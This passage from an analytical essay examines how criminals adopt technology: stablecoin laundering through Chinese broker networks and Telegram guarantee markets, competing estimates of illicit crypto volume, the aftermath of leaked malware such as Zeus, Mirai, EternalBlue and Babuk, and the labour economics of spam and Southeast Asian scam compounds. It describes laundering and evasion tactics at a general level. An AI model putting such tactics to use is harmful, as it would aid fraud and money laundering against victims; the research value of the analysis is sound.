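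Cryptocurrency gave these brokers a faster way to settle with each other. Security Boulevard's *Fast-Growing Chinese Crime Networks Launder 20% of Illicit Crypto* (2026) quotes Chris Urben, an investigator, who calls the rapid move from flying money and similar systems to cryptocurrency the biggest change in these networks in recent years. A trafficker who uses these brokers can adopt cryptocurrency without ever owning any, much as traffickers adopted encryption by buying a phone.

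Brokers usually chose stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose issuers try to keep them equal in value to an ordinary currency, most often the dollar. A broker who earns 2% on a deal cannot afford to hold bitcoin for three days if its price may drop by 5%. Tether's USDT, the largest stablecoin, removes most of that risk. It is also cheap to send, and dealers in many countries will exchange it for cash.

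The analysis company Chainalysis estimates that Bitcoin made up roughly 70% of illicit cryptocurrency transactions in 2020 and that stablecoins made up 84% in 2025, as Kim (2026) reports in *Illicit Crypto Hits All-Time High $154B; Stablecoins Lead at 84%*. The 2025 figure overstates the change among ordinary criminals. PYMNTS's *Crypto Crime Hits Record Levels as Nation-States Dodge Sanctions* attributes the jump in 2025 to A7A5, a rouble stablecoin that Russian firms use to get around sanctions. TRM Labs' figures for verified fraud should be free of this distortion, and they also show stablecoins rising from about 70% of victims' payments in 2024 to about 84% in 2025. Lawful users were moving to stablecoins too, so criminals were partly following the market.

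Scams helped create the supply of cryptocurrency that criminals need to cash out. Groups in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos run compounds where trafficked workers persuade people abroad to put money into fake investments. TRM Labs counted about $35 billion in cryptocurrency payments to fraud schemes worldwide in 2025. The scammers then need brokers who will take the coins and pay out cash or bank money. Traffickers with cash to move benefit from the same brokers, though the published figures do not show how often brokers match them directly with scammers. In 2025, European police found a broker network in Spain that took banknotes from criminal customers and gave them stablecoins. Police seized more than €30 million.

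### Guarantee markets

Guarantee markets give brokers and scammers who have never met a reason to trust each other. They are groups of Chinese-language channels on the messaging app Telegram, where merchants advertise stolen data, fake investment websites and money laundering. Each merchant leaves a deposit with the market, which can use it to compensate a cheated customer. This arrangement is a version of forum escrow, with payments in USDT.

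The largest was Huione Guarantee, part of a Cambodian conglomerate. It opened in 2021 and handled at least $31 billion, over a hundred times as much as Silk Road, as Robinson notes in the RUSI commentary. Incoming payments to its sister company, Huione Pay, grew from about $44 million in December 2020 to a peak of $4.7 billion in July 2025, according to TRM Labs. In December 2025 Huione Pay halted withdrawals after an apparent bank run, and that month's payments came to about $100 million.

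Customers began moving to other markets after American officials and Telegram acted against Huione in May 2025. Tudou Guarantee handled $14.6 billion before it closed in early 2026. Xinbi Guarantee, running since 2022, then became the leading market, with about $35 million a day and more than half a million users. It had processed over $24 billion by September 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury's announcement of sanctions against it, *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations* (2026). American authorities also seized $52.8 million from 52 wallets linked to the market (Reddick, 2026, *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*), or about a day and a half of its turnover.

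TRM Labs estimates that Chinese-language escrow and laundering services took in $123 million in 2020 and over $103 billion in 2025. Some of this growth must come from better detection, since analysts knew far fewer of the relevant addresses in 2020. But the increase is more than 800-fold, and Huione alone accounts for tens of billions of dollars, so most of it is probably real.

Bitcoin worked much the same way in 2021 as in 2015, but by 2021 a trafficker's broker could sell large amounts of cryptocurrency quickly, at a known price, almost anywhere in East and Southeast Asia. This liquidity seems to have determined how quickly offline groups adopted cryptocurrency. Other possible explanations include the pandemic, which made carrying cash harder, and tighter Chinese controls on moving money abroad. Both would have increased demand for brokers, but neither explains why the brokers chose dollar-pegged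 coins over bitcoin.

Criminals still use cash. Europol now regards cryptocurrency as an established way of hiding money across organized crime, but still describes desks that exchange cryptocurrency for cash as a critical service.

### Mixers and privacy coins

Secrecy cannot be criminals' main aim, because they still use bitcoin and USDT, whose payments anyone can follow. Tether can also freeze USDT, so its users again depend on a company that the authorities can pressure. Scammers have adapted by moving money on within about 48 hours. According to TRM Labs, many also convert it into coins that are harder to freeze, then back into stablecoins shortly before cashing out. They put up with all this because USDT is so easy to exchange.

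Mixers were an early attempt to fix Bitcoin's lack of privacy. A mixer pools coins from many users and pays each of them back with other people's coins, so that an observer cannot easily match payments in with payments out. One of the longest-running, Cryptomixer, processed over €1.3 billion in bitcoin between 2016 and November 2025, when police closed it, a modest sum next to Huione's. Some mixing methods are slow, and a single round can take an hour, according to Europol. Ransomware gangs have been turning to bridges, services that move value from one blockchain to another. According to TRM Labs, their use of bridges grew by 66% over 2024 and 2025 and their use of mixers fell by 37%, even though investigators can often trace transfers across bridges.

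Privacy coins conceal more than bitcoin does, but they have not replaced it on the dark web. Monero hides each sender among a group of possible senders, and Zcash can conceal the sender, the recipient and the amount. In early 2017, a market operator whose estimate Foley and colleagues cite put bitcoin's share of dark web transactions at 98%. Many exchanges later stopped dealing in Monero, which made it harder to buy and sell. A company with a few days to pay a ransom may find it difficult to buy a million dollars' worth. DarkSide charged less for payment in Monero, yet Colonial Pipeline paid in bitcoin. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) found that ransomware and dark web markets still relied mainly on bitcoin after most other illicit payments had moved to stablecoins.

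Recent evidence on Monero is contradictory. Europol reports that ransomware offenders are using privacy coins more. Gizmodo, drawing on Chainalysis, describes a shrinking share of illicit activity and mentions reports that criminals were leaving Monero for bitcoin because exchanges had dropped it. TRM Labs found that nearly half of the 21 dark web markets that opened in 2025 accepted only Monero. Analysts can see very little of what happens on Monero's ledger, so a falling share is weak evidence that criminals are using it less. The new markets may be small, so counting them may overstate Monero's use. Its use has most likely grown where buyers and sellers deal with each other repeatedly and can spend the coins on the same site, and much less where someone has to cash out a large sum.

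### How much crime uses cryptocurrency

Published estimates of the criminal share of cryptocurrency payments range from under 1% to almost half. Most of the gap comes from differences in what researchers counted and what they divided it by.

Foley and colleagues made the highest estimate. They took every bitcoin payment up to April 2017 and grouped addresses that had been used together in a payment, since whoever sends one payment from several addresses must control them all. They then looked for users with known links to crime. They found 1,016 through police seizures, another 448 through dark web forums, and about 6.2 million who had sent money to or received it from one of 17 dark web markets.

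Foley and colleagues estimated the number of undetected illegal users in two ways. The first sorted users by whom they traded with. It put the known illegal users in one community and everyone else in another, then moved any user who traded disproportionately with the other community, repeating this until nobody moved. The second was a statistical model that used traits such as efforts to hide payments, and corrected for police not catching offenders at random. They concluded that illegal users made 46% of bitcoin transactions by number and 23% by value, worth about $76 billion a year.

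This estimate is probably much too high as a measure of criminal payments. The method classes users as mainly legal or mainly illegal, then counts all the transactions of the illegal ones. Someone who bought cannabis once and traded bitcoin for years could add far more lawful money than criminal money to the total. The known illegal users alone accounted for 13% of all bitcoin payments by value, or at least $120 billion by 2017. Silk Road and AlphaBay together handled only about $1.2 billion, according to figures in the RUSI commentary.

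Foley and colleagues' percentage is also higher because they removed payments to and from known exchanges, which handle most of the money that moves on Bitcoin. They did this to measure trade in goods and services. The economists Igor Makarov and Antoinette Schoar kept those payments in and estimated in 2021 that illegal payments, scams and gambling together made up less than 3% of bitcoin volume. Foley and colleagues also warned of an error that would make their figure too low. Their known users came mostly from dark web markets, so the method probably missed ransomware, thefts and laundering that had no contact with those markets.

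Blockchain-analysis companies work from lists of addresses that they have linked to particular criminals, and add up the money those addresses receive.

| Estimate | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foley and colleagues | Yearly rate, April 2017 | All payments by bitcoin users classed as mainly illegal, leaving out exchanges | $76 billion, 23% of value |
| Makarov and Schoar | Published 2021 | Illegal payments, scams and gambling in bitcoin, including exchanges | Under 3% of volume |
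| TRM Labs | 2025 | Payments to known illicit addresses on five blockchains, plus thefts by hacking | $158 billion, 1.2% of volume |
| Chainalysis | 2025 | Payments to known illicit addresses | $154 billion, under 1% of transactions |

The 2025 totals from Chainalysis and TRM Labs are similar, but most of the money in both went to sanctioned entities rather than ordinary criminals. Sanctioned entities received $104 billion of Chainalysis's total, as Asia Times reported, and $93 billion of TRM Labs'. Without them, the estimates fall to about $50 billion and $65 billion. The firms' counts differ even for the single token A7A5, whose payments are public. TRM Labs counted $72 billion and Chainalysis $93 billion. TRM Labs also thinks that about a third of A7A5's trading volume was artificial, with the same money moving in circles.

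Tracing companies usually raise their totals after publication, as they link more addresses to criminals. Chainalysis first estimated illicit payments in 2023 at $24.2 billion, then a year later at $46.1 billion. The latest year's figure is therefore usually too low at first, and comparing it with revised figures for earlier years can make crime seem to be falling. Like other security firms, these companies benefit commercially from high estimates, but the share of transactions they classify as illicit is much lower than the share Foley and colleagues estimated.

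Laundering estimates differ even more. Chainalysis estimates that $82 billion of illicit cryptocurrency was laundered in 2025, up from $10 billion in 2020, and that Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it, according to The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto* (2026). TRM Labs' figure for Chinese-language services is over six times higher. According to a summary on the website of the exchange MEXC, one reason is that Chainalysis leaves out guarantee platforms, which it regards as places where launderers advertise. TRM Labs counts money flowing into them, so it may count the same dollar several times as it passes between services.

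Neither company's headline total measures how far traffickers have adopted cryptocurrency. TRM Labs excludes crimes that earn ordinary money which offenders later convert, because nothing on the ledger marks the coins as drug proceeds. If a group sells cocaine for euros and has a broker turn them into USDT, most of that money is missing from the total. TRM Labs separately estimates that launderers linked to drug cartels had moved over $3 billion in cryptocurrency by January 2026, most of it in the previous two years. Foley and colleagues cite an estimate that American drug users spent about $100 billion in 2010, so the known cartel money equals about 3% of one year's US drug sales. The true amount must be larger, but nothing published suggests that most drug money passes through cryptocurrency.

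## What happened when attack code became public

Encryption, crime kits and cryptocurrency each became easier to use over several years, while much else was changing, so it is hard to say how much any one improvement mattered. A leak, by contrast, can take a working criminal tool that only a few people have and make it free for anyone to download the next day. Economists call such an event a natural experiment when it changes one condition abruptly and leaves the others roughly as they were. Leaks are also the closest precedent for open-weight AI models, because nobody can recall the copies in either case.

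It is hard to isolate the effect of making attack code public, because owners tend to lose or give away their code when they are leaving the business. According to Hutchings and Clayton's *Configuring Zeus*, the creator of the banking malware Zeus had reportedly retired and sold the code to a rival in 2010, a year before it leaked. The people behind the Mirai botnet gave their code away nine days after a record-breaking attack drew the attention of the press and the police.

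The table lists six code releases and a gun design that spread much more slowly. First reuse is the earliest known use by someone other than the owners. Wider reuse means that several unconnected groups were using the release. The dates for wider reuse are approximate.

| Release | First reuse | Wider reuse | Who reused it | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus source code, about May 2011 | Soon after, as a rented service | Within a year, through offshoots | Sellers of hosted versions, developers of new kits | New Zeus botnets fell from 48 to 33 a month |
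| Mirai source code, 30 September 2016 | Three weeks or less | Two months | Rival botnet operators | 33 separate control networks, but fewer infected devices by February 2017 |
| EternalBlue exploit, 14 April 2017 | 10 to 18 days | Four weeks | Cryptocurrency miners, ransomware gangs, state-linked hackers | Over 300,000 computers hit by WannaCry |
| Babuk ransomware builder, June 2021 | Days | Unclear | Small-time extortionists | None measured |
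| Babuk source code, September 2021 | About three months at most | About a year | New and existing ransomware gangs | Ten derived programs for attacking company servers by mid-2023 |
| LockBit ransomware builder, September 2022 | About a week | Under a year | Small gangs | 312 samples, but no clear change in total ransoms |
| 3D-printed pistol design, May 2013 | Isolated cases within about a year | About seven years, with better designs | Hobbyists, extremists, a few gangs | No reliable count, but still rare among crime guns |

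### Free code and a shortage of money mules

When the Zeus code leaked, several security firms predicted more attacks on bank customers, because beginners would no longer have to pay for the kit.

In *Why Them?*, Tajalizadehkhoob, Asghari and colleagues (2014) tested this prediction with about 11,000 instruction files that Zeus botnets sent to infected computers between 2009 and early 2013. An average of 48 new botnets appeared each month before the leak and 33 afterwards. The botnets attacked about 600 websites a month, and the monthly total stayed below a fairly stable ceiling throughout.

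The likely reason is that the gangs were short of money mules to receive the stolen funds, not software. Each mule is useful only until the bank notices. A security architect at a multinational bank told the researchers that the bank used to block fraudulent transfers as soon as it detected them, but now let them run until it had identified the mule, so that the gang lost a mule each time.

The botnet counts have weaknesses. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues identified each botnet by its encryption key, and about 60% of the keys were active for a single day, so many may have been tests. The leaked code also went into new malware such as Citadel, and a collection of Zeus files may have missed some of it. Even so, if thousands of beginners had started robbing banks with the free code, the number of targets would probably have risen.

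Posts on criminal forums support Collier and colleagues' report that many people found the leaked code hard to use. Hutchings and Clayton searched a police archive of about 120 forums and found 65 messages about configuring Zeus. One member had infected a computer with the leaked code, but the computer never appeared in the control panel, and the member proposed that others "join forces" to work out why. Shortly after the leak, another member advertised a copy already installed on a server, with 1,000 infected computers included, for $250 and then $50 a month.

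### More operators, fewer devices

Mirai took over internet-connected devices such as cameras and home routers, mostly by trying factory-set passwords, and used them to flood websites with traffic. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, tracked it for seven months using decoy devices, internet address records and a program that posed as an infected device to collect the operators' commands. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours in August 2016 and controlled 200,000 to 300,000 in September.

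Its author posted the code on a hacking forum on 30 September. Three weeks later, someone attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and disrupted Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. The commands came from a different control network than those in the earlier attacks. The operator's other targets included PlayStation and Xbox servers, so the operator was probably after gaming companies and cut off much of the web by accident.

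By the end of February 2017, Antonakakis and colleagues had identified 33 control networks that shared no infrastructure. They had also recorded 15,194 attacks on 5,046 victims, almost all after the code's release. Some operators attacked targets for money. Daniel Kaye, a British hacker, later admitted attacking the Liberian phone company Lonestar after someone at a competitor hired him.

Mirai infections peaked at 600,000 in late November, when one operator added a way to infect routers that was not in the published code. Deutsche Telekom soon repaired its customers' routers. By late February, despite the new operators, only about 100,000 infected devices remained, fewer than before the release. Mirai reached saturation within months because these operators were competing for the same badly protected devices, and Mirai removed rival malware from any device it entered. Operators also attacked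 one another, targeting 47 of the 484 control servers.

Operators seem to have gained little from understanding the published code, which was evidently good enough to use as it was. By one internet provider's records, the network that attacked Dyn became the largest, though its software showed no sign of development. Another operator kept improving its version but ranked only 19th of 33.

Mirai's imitators remained active long after its creators were arrested. Joven (2018), in *Mirai Beyond the Aftermath*, counted 13,281 samples of malware for internet-connected devices in 2016 and 80,853 in 2018. Sample counts are a poor guide to the number of offenders, though. SecurityWeek reported that the security company Fortinet had traced four Mirai-based botnets with different names to one author.

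### A spy agency's exploit

The US National Security Agency had kept EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows, for its own use. Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017, and a month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. Computers without the update were still vulnerable.

Criminals first used the code quietly, in a program called Adylkuzz that broke into computers and used them to generate cryptocurrency. It had been spreading since at least 2 May and perhaps since 24 April, according to AFP's *Another large-scale cyberattack underway* (2017). The security company that found Adylkuzz told AFP it was "much bigger than WannaCry" but also said it did not know the program's actual size.

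WannaCry, the ransomware that made EternalBlue famous, appeared on 12 May and infected more than 300,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. The security company Symantec found that almost the same program had been in use since February, but it had spread with stolen passwords and reached only a handful of organizations. Adding the exploit allowed it to spread worldwide.

The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry. The attackers collected only about $140,000, less than 50 cents for each infected computer, so the attack would have been a poor model for a profit-seeking gang. Within weeks, Cisco Talos nevertheless found other malware using the same leaked tools, including another strain of ransomware.

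ESET (2018) saw attempts to use EternalBlue drop to hundreds a day after WannaCry, then rise again from September 2017 and reach a new peak in April 2018. By spring 2019, two years after Microsoft's fix, the company was blocking hundreds of thousands a day (SC Magazine, 2019). A single infected computer can make thousands of attempts, so the number of attackers probably grew much less. But the continued attempts fit Allodi and Massacci's finding that attackers keep using an old exploit while enough victims remain vulnerable to it.

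### Ransomware that comes ready to use

The Babuk gang, which had extorted the Washington police, broke up in 2021, and its software leaked in two stages. In June its builder appeared online, a program that produces finished ransomware and the matching program for unlocking files. Within days someone was using it to demand about $210 each from victims around the world. In September a person who claimed to be a member published the source code, which a programmer has to understand and turn into a working program. Rook, one of the earliest new strains that researchers traced to the source code, appeared about twelve weeks later.

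We would expect this difference in speed if packaging matters, although one pair of leaks from one gang is weak evidence. The source code eventually had the larger effect. In 2023 the research group SentinelLabs identified ten ransomware families whose programs for attacking VMware servers, which each run many virtual computers for a company, came from Babuk's source code. Few gangs had the expertise to write such a program themselves.

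The builder for LockBit's then-latest ransomware leaked on 21 September 2022, apparently through a developer who had quarrelled with the gang. About a week later, a group called Bl00dy was using it. Bl00dy had previously relied on code leaked from two other gangs, Babuk and Conti. The security company Kaspersky reported in August 2023 that 312 of the 396 LockBit samples it had examined were made with the leaked builder.

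Total ransom payments had no obvious relation to the leaks. By Chainalysis's count, victims paid less in 2022, the year after the Babuk leaks, than in 2021. Payments then reached a record of more than $1 billion in 2023 and fell again in 2024. A free builder saves an affiliate the supplier's share of the ransom, but someone still has to break into a company. Leaks also help defenders a little. The leaked Babuk code included keys that let the antivirus company Avast release a free program to unlock some victims' files.

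### Tools that defenders publish

Security professionals test their clients' defences by attacking them, and many publish the tools they write. *Advanced Pasta Threat* (Litvak, 2020) describes a long dispute over this practice. Critics say it gives criminals free tools and saves them the cost of developing their own. Supporters say the tools help train defenders and bring new people into an understaffed profession.

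Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, compiled dozens of published tools in many configurations, extracted the resulting code patterns, and searched for them in a database of malware whose users Intezer or others had identified. For tools that leave no such patterns, Litvak relied on security companies' reports to map who used them. ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) put the total number of tools at 129.

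Attackers of every kind, from low-level gangs to intelligence services, were using the public tools. They mostly adopted programs for controlling computers remotely and code that helps malware hide in memory. They rarely adopted tools that required deeper understanding, even clearly powerful ones. They also neglected most public tools for stealing passwords, because forums sold better ones.

Litvak concluded that developers should make their attack tools harder to use. The observation about complexity fits what the history of encryption suggests, but Litvak does not seem to have scored the tools for difficulty before checking who used them. The password stealers also show a limit to the advice, because criminals who cannot use a public tool may buy a private one, which costs them money but does not stop them.

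In The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020), Litvak says criminals borrow more code than governments do because a state agency can pay for its own development, while a criminal gang has to economize. Litvak ranked most cybercriminals as moderately skilled, able to adapt a public tool and fit it into their own. Less skilled users copied code they did not understand and often left incriminating traces in it.

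Criminals' choice of tools supports the point about ease of use. In 2020 the security company Recorded Future found two security testing tools, Cobalt Strike and Metasploit, on 25% of the malware control servers it had detected. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* reports that the company attributed this to the tools' graphical interfaces and thorough documentation. Criminals pirated Cobalt Strike, which costs thousands of dollars a year, even though free alternatives existed.

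### Publishing the flaw

Researchers who find a flaw in software usually announce it, ideally with a fix, so that users can protect themselves. Attackers read the announcements too, and skilled ones can work out a flaw by studying the fix.

*Before We Knew It* (2012) gives the most alarming figures. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş used records from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone announced them, for about ten months on average. After the announcement, attacks on these flaws multiplied by between 2 and 100,000, as methods that a few people had kept secret became widely available. But the study covered only flaws that malware was known to use, and most flaws are never attacked.

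Studies of more ordinary flaws found smaller effects. Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra (2011) examined security alerts from 960 clients of an American company. When researchers announced a flaw without first giving the manufacturer time to fix it, attacks began sooner and reached slightly more clients, but the total volume of attacks was slightly lower. Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang (2006) used decoy computers and found that releasing a fix for a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks, which then died down.

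Attackers seem to respond more to working exploit code than to a description of a flaw. Kenna Security and Cyentia found in *Prioritization to Prediction* (2018) that attackers were about seven times as likely to use a flaw if someone had published an exploit for it. The true effect must be smaller, because researchers prefer to write exploits for flaws that attackers would want anyway.

The effort an attack requires also separates the attacks criminals adopt fastest from those they barely use. Collier and Clayton (2022) note in *A “sophisticated attack”?* that most truly novel attacks never see large-scale use, or take years to become useful to criminals. One example is Rowhammer, a way of corrupting a computer's memory that researchers announced in 2014. Heartbleed, announced the same year, let anyone read parts of a web server's memory with a simple request, and attacks began within hours.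 A 19-year-old Canadian took about 900 people's social insurance numbers from the national tax agency before it could close the hole.

### Guns from a printer

In May 2013 the American activist Cody Wilson released designs for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of 3D-printed plastic. People downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days, which is more downloads than most malware gets. The US State Department then ordered the files offline, but copies have circulated ever since.

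Criminals hardly used the 3D-printed gun, because it was a bad gun. When American federal agents tested copies, one fired eight shots and another, made from a different plastic, burst on the first. Making one also required a printer, patience and some mechanical sense. Failure was more dangerous than with malware, because a gun that fails may take off the user's hand, while someone whose malware fails can try again.

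Offenders also had better alternatives to printed guns. The United States has more civilian-owned guns than people, and criminals can buy stolen ones or have a friend buy one for them. In Europe, where guns are scarcer, traffickers sell converted blank-firing pistols and old military weapons. A printed gun made sense mainly for someone with no criminal contacts, which describes a lone extremist better than an organized crime group.

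American criminals wanted guns without serial numbers. Police sent about 1,600 home-assembled guns for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, though some of the increase reflects better reporting. Most of these guns came from commercial kits of nearly finished parts, which buyers could complete at home. 3D printing was more successful for making add-ons to ordinary guns. Police have found growing numbers of small illegal devices that make a pistol fire automatically, and some of these are printed.

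Use of whole printed guns began to spread after 2020, when designers released a more durable semi-automatic weapon meant for countries with strict gun laws. Police in several European countries have since found workshops making printed guns, and rebels in Myanmar have carried them in combat. Adoption lagged by about seven years, until a design was reliable enough to trust.

### A trade that borrows

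Collier and Clayton argue that this dependence on other people's work is normal. Academics, security professionals and state agencies discover nearly all genuinely new kinds of attack, and specialist suppliers mostly copy code that is already public. The offenders who use the suppliers' tools need business sense more than technical knowledge. They say phishing kits have barely changed in 15 years.

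The public tends to think attacks are more sophisticated than they are because almost everyone involved benefits from describing them that way. Victims can excuse their poor defences, police can excuse their failure to make an arrest, and security companies can sell products. The British internet provider TalkTalk blamed "very smart" criminals for a 2015 breach that teenagers had carried out with a method older than they were.

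Some criminals do develop new attacks. In 2023 the ransomware group Cl0p used a previously unknown flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit to steal data from more than 2,000 organizations, though the flaw was of the same familiar type that the teenagers had used against TalkTalk. *Understanding and Characterizing the Cybercriminal Ecosystem Enabling Attack Innovation at Scale* (Campobasso, 2024) found that many underground markets seem to sell only old passwords and obsolete malware, while markets that trade in newer methods tend to be closed and vet their sellers. One of these, the invitation-only Genesis Market, offered a new service that let buyers impersonate internet users in bulk.

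If offenders mostly borrow technology, adoption depends on how nearly finished it is when they find it. Collier and Clayton call the skill barrier nonlinear, meaning that one capable person who gets over it can remove it for everyone else. Someone had already done this for Mirai and the ransomware builders, and other people were using them within days or weeks. Zeus needed someone to set it up, so newcomers rented it. The Liberator barely worked, and free files did not make up for that.

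Quick reuse did not always increase harm, which rose most where the release gave attackers something they had lacked. WannaCry's operators already had ransomware, and the release gave them a way to spread it. Zeus users had plenty of malware but too few money mules, so free code changed little. In Mirai's case, attackers had lacked the code itself, and after its release attacks multiplied until vulnerable devices ran short.

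### Leaks that nobody remembers

The evidence here is only six leaks and one gun, and none of these cases has a proper control group. The number of badly protected cameras was growing in 2016 regardless of Mirai, and ransomware was already a large business when Babuk's code came out. The best comparisons are within a single case, such as WannaCry before and after it added EternalBlue.

A more serious problem is that people remember a leak because something happened afterwards. Joven lists four earlier botnets of internet-connected devices whose code became public: Hydra in 2008, Aidra in 2012, and Wifatch and Bashlite in 2014. None is nearly as well known as Mirai, and nobody seems to have measured the effects of their release. A study of every leak might find that offenders ignore most of the freely available code. It would also have to account for slow effects, because Mirai itself was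 developed from Bashlite.

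## Labour costs and scale: when crime is automated

Mirai spread within hours because a program did all the work, but Zeus gangs had to recruit their money mules one at a time. Most profitable crimes involve both kinds of task, and offenders decide for each task whether to use a machine or a person.

A machine usually costs a lot to set up and little to run, while a person costs about the same for every task. If F is the price of the machine, m its running cost per task and w the cost of having a person do the task, automation pays once the number of tasks n is large enough:

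n > F / (w − m)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a messaging program costs $10,000 up front and almost nothing to run. If workers cost 2 cents a message, the program pays for itself after 500,000 messages. If they cost half a cent, it takes 2 million. As with David's reaper, cheap labour can delay automation for years, even when potential users know the technology exists.

The formula assumes that the machine does the job as well as the person. Machines matched people at sending messages long before they could hold a conversation.

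### Contact at almost no cost

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to its cost. He says few attacks qualify, because any attack that takes effort for each target is ruled out. Spam does qualify, and the best measurements of it show that sending it by hand would not be worthwhile.

In spring 2008, computer scientists in California infiltrated Storm, a large botnet that sent spam. They changed the links in some of the messages Storm was already sending, so people who clicked reached harmless copies of the advertised sites. One of the advertised sites was an online pharmacy that mostly sold "male-enhancement" pills.

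| Stage | Pharmacy emails |
|---|---|
| Emails that Storm tried to send in 26 days | 347.6 million |
| Emails that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82.7 million |
| People who visited the site | 10,522 |
| People who tried to buy | 28 |

One in every 12.4 million emails led to an order. The 28 orders brought in about $2,700, or less than $8 per million emails. Someone sending an email by hand every ten seconds would have earned less than a third of a cent an hour, so the work would have lost money at any realistic wage.

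Even automated spam was barely profitable. Spammers for hire charged a little under $80 per million emails, so sending this campaign through them would have cost over $25,000. The researchers concluded that Storm's owners were probably advertising the pharmacy themselves, because only they could send the messages without paying that price. The researchers saw about 1.5% of the botnet's activity and estimated that the whole pharmacy campaign could bring in about $3.5 million a year, to be shared with the pharmacy. The sample had only 28 buyers, and they warned against applying its rates to other campaigns, but other estimates are also low. Herley cites one that put the revenue of all the world's spammers at tens of millions of dollars a year.

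Storm's other emails required less of recipients, who only had to open a fake electronic postcard that would have infected their computers. About one recipient in 230,000 opened it. Each infected computer could then send more spam.

Robocalls, which play a recorded message, follow the same logic. In 2018 the US Federal Communications Commission fined Adrian Abramovich, a Florida marketer, $120 million for almost 97 million calls in the last three months of 2016. The recordings offered holiday deals from well-known travel companies. Matching that volume by hand would have taken about 2,200 people, each dialling a number every minute for eight hours a day. The automated calls found the few interested people, who pressed 1 to reach a live salesperson.

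### The price of a fruitless reply

Most people who answer a scam email never send money, and somebody has to spend time on them before that becomes clear. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, built a model around this cost. The scammer's average return per person contacted is

R = d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C

Here d is the share of people who are viable victims, those who would eventually pay. Viable people reply at rate t and non-viable people at rate f. G is the gain from a victim, C is the cost of handling a fruitless reply, and sending the email costs nothing.

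In an invented example, d = 0.0001, t = 0.5, f = 0.01 and G = $2,000. A million recipients then include 100 viable victims, of whom 50 reply and bring in $100,000. Another 9,999 people reply but pay nothing. The scheme breaks even if each of these 9,999 replies costs about $10 to handle. At $20 it loses about $100,000, and at $5 it earns about $50,000.

The scammer can also change who replies. In one online collection of scam emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% other West African countries, although many people associate such stories with fraud. Herley argues that a far-fetched story helps the scammer because sceptical people ignore it. The table compares the email in the example with an invented far-fetched one, which attracts half as many victims but only a tenth as many fruitless replies.

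| Email | Victims per million | Fruitless replies | Profit at $20 a reply | Profit at $5 | Profit at $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 50 | 9,999 | −$100,000 | $50,000 | $90,000 |
| Far-fetched | 25 | 1,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 | $49,000 |

Scammers do better with the far-fetched email when replies are expensive to handle, and with the plausible one when handling a reply costs less than about $5.60. If handling becomes cheaper, scammers should therefore write more believable messages and spend time on more doubtful prospects. People who were once not worth the trouble would become targets.

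Herley's arithmetic holds whatever the scammers' reasons for mentioning Nigeria, but he did not test his explanation against their actual earnings. Offenders copy one another a great deal, and copying alone would also produce thousands of messages about Nigeria.

Large employers also have an advantage in scams that take a lot of labour because they can survive a run of bad luck. Suppose a scammer spends $20 on each prospect and one in a thousand pays $20,000. Herley calculates that someone who starts with $10,000 has a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a single victim.

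### Why scam compounds used people

The scam compounds of Southeast Asia are the largest such employers. They hold as many as 300,000 workers in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, according to The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026). Many answered fake advertisements for well-paid jobs. Fortune (2025) describes working days of 12 to 16 hours.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in scam operations, 115 of them low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors. The scam it describes has three stages. Workers first message strangers and ask about their jobs, families and investments, dropping anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to answer. They then spend weeks or months winning the trust of the rest. Finally, senior staff persuade the victim to put money into a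 fake investment platform. In one Myanmar operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages.

Workers in scam compounds followed scripts, often by copying and pasting, but until late 2022 no available program could keep up a convincing conversation for weeks. When the compounds grew quickly during the pandemic, their choice was therefore between cheap and expensive workers. These workers contacted people on a scale that resembles spam. DVB's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026) describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar. Koorimannil posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman, chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift and had four days to make each one fall in love. In a month he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries, while supervisors with electric batons walked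 among the desks.

This workload makes human conversation very cheap. Suppose, as an invented figure, that food, guards, bribes and a bed for one captive worker cost $1,000 a month. If the worker does 30 shifts a month with 100 conversations in each, every conversation costs about 33 cents a day, and a target dropped after ten days has cost about $3.30. The same ten days with a willing employee on $5,000 a month would cost about $16.70. Since the break-even point in the example above was $10, forced labour makes a profit there and paid labour makes a loss.

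Compounds can probably afford more than that, because their victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Coercion also helps them keep and supervise workers. *The Role of Informal Workers in Online Economic Crime* (Paquet-Clouston, 2021) found that online offenders who hire freelance IT workers may lose much of the benefit to the costs of finding, replacing and supervising them. A compound reduces these costs by locking workers in, setting quotas and providing scripts that newcomers can learn quickly. Debts for inflated living charges also make it harder for workers to leave.

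Chatbots have been able to handle much of the conversation in a scam since about 2023, and by 2025 workers in scam compounds were using ChatGPT to write and translate messages. Yet Gressel and colleagues received no reports of a compound that had automated the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said this was mainly because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to AI models.

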